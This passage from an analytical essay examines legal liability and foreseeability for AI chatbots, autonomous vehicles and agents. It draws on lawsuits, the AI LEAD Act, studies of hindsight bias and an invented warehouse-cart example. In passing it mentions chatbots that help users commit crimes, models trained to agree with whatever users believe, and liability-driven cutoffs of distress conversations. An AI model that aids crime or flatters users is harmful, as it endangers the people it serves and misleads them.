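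The difference in control is large enough that the fertiliser cases should not protect a developer whose chatbot gave detailed help with a crime when the user's messages made the criminal purpose clear. Liability can't depend on whether an employee read those messages, or a company could avoid it by making sure that none did. The fertiliser cases fit better when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer then can't see what users ask or withdraw the model from a dangerous user, so its main chance to prevent harm comes before release.

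### The case against expanding liability

Critics of the suits worry most about speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE urged Conway to let an appeals court quickly review her *Garcia* ruling, in which she declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. FIRE argued that early decisions about a new technology shape later ones, and that uncertainty discourages expression. The concern is reasonable, because people use chatbots to learn about suicide, weapons and extremism for research, fiction and their own protection, and a developer facing large damages might block all of these uses.

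Critics also worry about the number of cases. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman suggested that rulings like Conway's would attract more suits, which he thought might either fail in the end or "overrun and extinguish the AI industry." The growth of the California litigation supports his prediction of more suits. There is less sign that they threaten the industry's survival, since the largest developers have continued to grow.

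Liability could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A company that fears being sued over conversations about suicide may end them at the first sign of distress, even when the chatbot is helping. Closer monitoring would give every user less privacy, and a developer that looks for signs of danger creates evidence of what it knew. Courts could reduce both problems by judging whether a safeguard was reasonable when the company chose it, instead of treating every death as proof of a defect.

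These arguments are strongest against liability for information that is freely available elsewhere. They are much weaker against claims over missing age checks or a model trained to agree with whatever a user believes. None of them gives much support to the terms of use as a defence. A critic could think that OpenAI owed Adam Raine no further precautions without thinking that a contract clause made his behaviour unforeseeable.

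### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court.

The bill would make developers responsible for foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, much as the Restatement (Third) does. It would not require them to warn about obvious dangers, but would presume that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18. It treats intentional misuse mainly as a matter for deployers, the people or businesses that put a system to use. A deployer that caused harm by deliberately using a system against its intended purpose could be liable as if it had developed the system.

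The bill would also forbid contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A developer could still ban dangerous uses and close the accounts of people who broke the rules, but it could not use the contract to escape a claim. Courts would have to decide which misuse was foreseeable, and whether a crime such as the Florida shooting broke the chain of causation.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though members of the next Congress could reintroduce it.

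## Whether foreseeable behaviour can be identified before anyone is harmed

The AI LEAD Act would hold developers responsible for foreseeable risks, as most American courts already do with manufacturers. Courts decide what was foreseeable after someone has been hurt, but developers have to decide earlier, when they choose what goes into the set B. The standard can guide their design only if they can identify the foreseeable risks at that stage.

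Identifying the relevant behaviour in advance is mainly a problem for the foreseeability view. A developer who models only lawful behaviour can look up the rules, and one who models everything possible can start from physics. There is no comparable source for what is foreseeable, and some legal scholars doubt that the term has a fixed meaning.

### How the description changes the answer

The judges in the Maryland cologne case recognised that almost any event can seem foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how much detail you use to describe it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects both sides in AI lawsuits to exploit this, with injured people describing the risk in general terms so that it seems foreseeable and developers describing the exact chain of events so that it doesn't.

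The probability of an event also depends on how specifically it is described. Suppose a car encounters a person crossing mid-block on 1 trip in 10,000, 1 in 20 of those people is pushing a bicycle, and 1 in 10 of the people with bicycles is crossing in the dark. The same encounter is then a 1 in 10,000 event if described only as a person crossing mid-block, but a 1 in 2 million event if the description includes the bicycle and the darkness.

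Courts have reached strange results when deciding what was foreseeable. *Purging Foreseeability* (Cardi, 2005) cites a 1921 Texas case in which a man with a wooden leg tried to pull a car out of a pothole. His wooden leg stuck in the mud, and a loop in the tow rope caught his good leg and broke it. The court found this foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and a spark from a welder's torch set it alight. The judges held that the ship's crew could have foreseen the oil fouling the docks but not burning them. In a later suit over the same fire, the same court heard different evidence and found that the crew should have foreseen the fire.

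*Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article, accepts that "foreseeability" has no definite meaning in the abstract. It argues that the law handles this through conventions, some of which set how generally judges and juries should describe an event in a recurring type of case. The "general field of danger" in the cologne case works this way. Designers can also agree on conventions in advance, such as the basic scenarios in IEEE 2846.

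A human model could sensibly describe each behaviour as broadly as possible, provided the system should respond in the same way to every case the description covers. A car should brake for anyone about to enter its lane, so "a person crossing away from a crosswalk" is specific enough. "Misuse" is too broad, because no single response covers all of it. "A person pushing a bicycle in the dark" needs its own entry only if the car's sensors or predictions handle that person differently, as Uber's did.

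### Cardi's objection and the Restatement

In an American negligence case, a judge may use foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. A jury may use it to decide whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm to be its proximate cause.

Cardi objects to using foreseeability to decide duty. He argues that the concept is so flexible that judges treat similar cases differently and can hide their real reasons behind it. It also lets judges decide questions that belong to the jury, since whether a defendant was careless depends largely on whether the risk was foreseeable.

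He was writing in support of a draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, a separate volume from the one on products. Under its rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. The final version, which the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, does not use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists (Steenson, 2023). *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?* (Sloven, 2015) recounts that Iowa's highest court had already taken this approach in 2009. Wisconsin, New Mexico, Kentucky and Arizona have also removed foreseeability from duty, though Arizona's highest court rejected the Restatement's broader rule. Abungu finds that most states still use foreseeability to decide duty, usually by examining the facts of the particular injury.

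The reform changes less for developers than it seems to. Foreseeability remains part of breach and proximate cause, so developers still have to ask what people are likely to do. The only difference is that they are less likely to persuade a judge to dismiss a case before a jury hears it, and Cardi himself expected few outcomes to change.

Cardi's account of breach is more useful, because it partly solves the problem of description. If two friends get equally drunk and drive home, and one knocks down a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent. Cardi explains that breach depends on the whole range of harm each driver risked, not on the harm that resulted. A designer can assess that range in advance. Proximate cause depends on the particular injury, but it limits what a careless defendant must pay for, so a designer can take reasonable care without predicting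 that injury.

Abungu proposes that states which consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty of care exists should apply it to broad categories of harm. Courts would accept that an autonomous AI agent may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or pursuing the wrong goal, and juries would consider the details later. This is a reasonable way to stop developers from escaping a trial by pointing to an unusual chain of events, but an engineer would need much narrower categories to identify foreseeable behaviour before anyone is harmed.

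### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

Even with an agreed description, a jury knows that the accident happened, which the designer did not know. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to employ a bridge operator in winter, when no boats were running. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

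An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent a year, and the researchers told the students so. They then varied only the point in time:

- 25 students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided.
- 51 students heard almost identical evidence at a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery.

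At the planning meeting, 24 percent of the students chose to hire an operator, while 57 percent of those at the trial held that the city should have done so. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the students who heard it, 56 percent found against the city, compared with 58 percent of the others.

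The students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and the researchers left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case. A trial, unlike a meeting, also invites people to assign blame. But later experiments, including those of Hastie and Viscusi (1998) and Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), also found that people who know about a bad outcome consider it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. The effect tends to be larger when the harm is worse.

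Kamin and Rachlinski mention another possible explanation, that people underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If so, it was the planning group that misjudged the danger, and designers are likely to do the same.

Changing an estimate after an accident can also be rational. *Hindsight Evidence*, another law review article, argues that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was, and that courts treat such evidence inconsistently. Suppose the city thought the yearly chance of a flood was either 2 percent or 12 percent and had no reason to prefer either figure. Its best estimate was 7 percent, too low to justify an operator. A flood in the first year makes the higher figure six times as likely as the lower one, which raises the estimate to about 10.6 percent. A juror who reasons this way has learned something about the river, but the city could not have known it when it made its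 decision.

Developers can reduce hindsight bias by recording and dating their estimates and reasons before release. In earlier experiments, people showed less of this bias when they had to state reasons why things might have turned out differently. The record would give a jury those reasons, and would also show if a developer had never considered the behaviour.

### Errors that users cannot detect

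*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes a different problem, which arises when people use AI to help make decisions. Suppose a program tells a doctor that a patient has a rare disease the doctor had not considered. The program is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't, so the doctor often has no way to tell a correct diagnosis from a mistaken one. If using the program was reasonable, extra care would not have caught the error, so a court must hold the doctor liable for all such errors or for none. Selbst expects many injured patients would get no compensation.

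More transparent software helps people catch some errors. In one study, researchers could see that a model rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma. These patients had probably done better because they sought help early and got emergency treatment. A doctor who saw that link would know not to rely on it. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, a doctor would not know how to interpret it.

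His argument is about whether users can foresee the AI's errors, and it should not excuse developers who fail to foresee the users' errors. If doctors can't detect a certain kind of mistake, a developer can predict that they will act on it. It is therefore unrealistic to assume in a human model that the doctor will catch the program's mistakes, much as it was unrealistic to assume that drivers using Autopilot would keep watching the road.

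Selbst also accepts that the general kind of harm remains foreseeable. A diagnostic program may make mistakes nobody expected, but they will still be misdiagnoses. He made this point about single-purpose tools and thought it might not hold for more general systems. Many AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with a range of tools. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that when such an agent causes harm, the user may not have chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

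Abungu replies that this unpredictability results from developers' choice to give up transparency and control for performance. The argument is convincing about control, since a developer can require an agent to ask before it spends money or switches on a stove. It is weaker about transparency, because Abungu suggests simpler models such as decision trees, and no decision tree can do the work of a modern AI agent.

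### What 50,000 trips can reveal

Developers can avoid much of this argument when behaviour is common enough to count. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of trips, the chance of not meeting it in n independent trips is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If one trip in 10,000 meets a person crossing mid-block, 50,000 trips should meet about five, and the chance of meeting none is 0.7 percent. A company with that much experience can't plausibly claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable. The answer changes quickly for rarer behaviour:

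| How often the behaviour occurs | Expected number in 50,000 trips | Chance of meeting none | Trips needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 5 | 0.7% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 0.5 | 61% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million trips | 0.05 | 95% | 3 million |

If a behaviour never appears in 50,000 trips, the 3/n rule applied earlier to Waymo's cars shows only that its rate is probably below about 1 in 17,000. A company planning 10 million trips a year could still face up to 600 cases annually. The scale of the planned release should therefore influence what counts as foreseeable, but IEEE 2846's test of a "credible or measurable" rate does not account for scale.

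The formula also assumes that the test trips resemble later ones. If people cross mid-block mainly at night and the company tests only by day, it may not see any of these crossings, even in a million trips. Somebody also has to record the encounters and pass them on. Uber's operators saw jaywalkers routinely, but its engineers did not change the software.

A new product has no usage data, so its developer has to start with similar products. People had been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. That history was enough to predict that some people would tell a modern chatbot about thoughts of suicide, though not how many.

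A pilot study can then provide a first estimate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a one-week pilot with 1,000 users would have a 22 percent chance of including no one who shows these signs, while one with 5,000 users would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. A fairly small trial can therefore reveal a common danger if its users resemble the public and someone looks for the signs.

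How often people do something doesn't by itself determine what a reasonable developer should do about it. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) helps to explain why. In law, the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A model of human behaviour should still include the average driver's texting, because it describes what people do.

### How developers learn about misuse

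Developers learn most of what they know about misuse gradually, after release. Lawyers say that a company has notice of a danger once it knows about it or has information from which it should know. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case that Rane discusses, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's property. The neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he replied that he would chance it. Such warnings make it unnecessary to ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the danger.

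Earlier incidents can also give notice, even if they differ in detail. In *Piazza v. Kellim*, an Oregon case, someone was killed in an attack outside a nightclub where underage customers were queuing. The court held that a history of assaults at and near the club, if proved, could allow a jury to find that the owners should have foreseen a violent attack there. The earlier incidents only had to make this general kind of harm foreseeable. A clean record is weaker evidence that harm was unforeseeable. Faberge lost its case even though it had sold its cologne for 27 years without a reported accident.

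A developer's duty of care may continue after release. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, explains that a negligence rule for AI would cover maintenance as well as design, testing and deployment. Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to systematically collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use the results to update their risk assessments. They will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. In the United States, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021.

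Crash reports leave out near misses, which are far more common than crashes and reveal the same behaviour. A company that waits for injuries will therefore learn more slowly than one that records sudden braking, manual takeovers and complaints.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to misuse a system or make it fail, can find problems before release. The AI Act requires this kind of adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. If red-teamers show that a behaviour is possible, it belongs on the list of candidates for B. They can't show how common it is, because their job is to misuse the system.

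Developers also need to know how much they have missed. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough answer. The chance that the next report will describe a new kind of behaviour is about

(number of kinds reported exactly once) / (total number of reports).

If a company has 2,000 misuse reports and 60 kinds of misuse appear only once, about 3 percent of future reports will describe a new kind of misuse. This estimate holds only while people keep using the product in the same way, and it doesn't show whether the new behaviour will be dangerous. But a high figure is a good reason to keep testing or to release the product to fewer people at first.

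### From a first report to a decision

The following example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how a developer could put these ideas into practice. A company sells a self-driving cart that carries goods around warehouses. A customer reports that a worker rode on the cart and fell off when it braked, but was not hurt.

The company first records the report and describes the behaviour as "a person's weight is on the platform while the cart is moving." This also covers someone who kneels on the cart to reach a shelf. The company rejects "a worker rode to the canteen" as too narrow and "misuse" as too broad.

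The company then estimates how often people climb onto the carts. The carts already weigh their loads, and in 200,000 recorded trips the weight changed 20 times as if a person had climbed on, or once in 10,000 trips. Because 20 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be about 50% higher, so the company uses 1.5 in 10,000.

Next it estimates the harm. Tests with a dummy and injury records for similar vehicles suggest that 1 ride in 500 causes an injury, with an average loss of $50,000. A cart makes about 100,000 trips in its lifetime and would carry 15 riders, so the expected loss is

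15 × 1/500 × $50,000 = $1,500 per cart.

The company considers three precautions:

- **Redesign:** a sloped cover would prevent nearly all riding but cost $2,000 per cart, mainly in lost loading space.
- **Guard:** a software update would stop the cart when someone climbs on. It would cost $200 per cart, including the cost of false alarms, and prevent 90 percent of the harm, worth $1,350.
- **Warning:** a $5 label would prevent about a tenth of the remaining $150 of harm, worth $15.

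On these figures, the company should install the update, add the label and accept the remaining $135 of expected harm per cart. It also has to add riders to the cart's model of people, because a cart that brakes hard when someone climbs on could throw them off. The software should slow the cart gently instead.

European law already covers some of these steps, or soon will, but others are proposals:

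| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Investigate complaints and keep a register | Machinery Regulation, where the risk calls for it |
| Choose the broadest description with a single response | Proposal |
| Estimate how likely and how severe injuries would be | Machinery Regulation |
| Use the high end of the plausible range | Proposal |
| Consider redesign first, then guards, then warnings | Machinery Regulation |
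| Compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents | Part of the risk-utility test in many American courts |
| Document the remaining risk and tell users about it | Machinery Regulation |
| Set a rate in advance that reopens the decision | Proposal |

The Machinery Regulation may require more than the cost comparison would justify, because it puts redesign ahead of other safety measures. An inspector might not accept that the sloped cover was too expensive.

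In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) proposes two further requirements for AI systems. Outsiders should be able to verify the data and code behind a developer's evaluations, and an approved model should be reviewed again before anyone uses it for a different purpose. For example, if the company began selling its carts to hospitals, it would have to repeat the analysis for patients and visiting children.

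The carts' weight sensors will keep counting people who climb on, so the company can use them to set the rate at which it would reopen the decision. If the rate stays at 20 in 200,000 trips, a count above 30 in that many trips would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The company could therefore agree in advance to reconsider the sloped cover if the count passes 30 or anyone is seriously injured.
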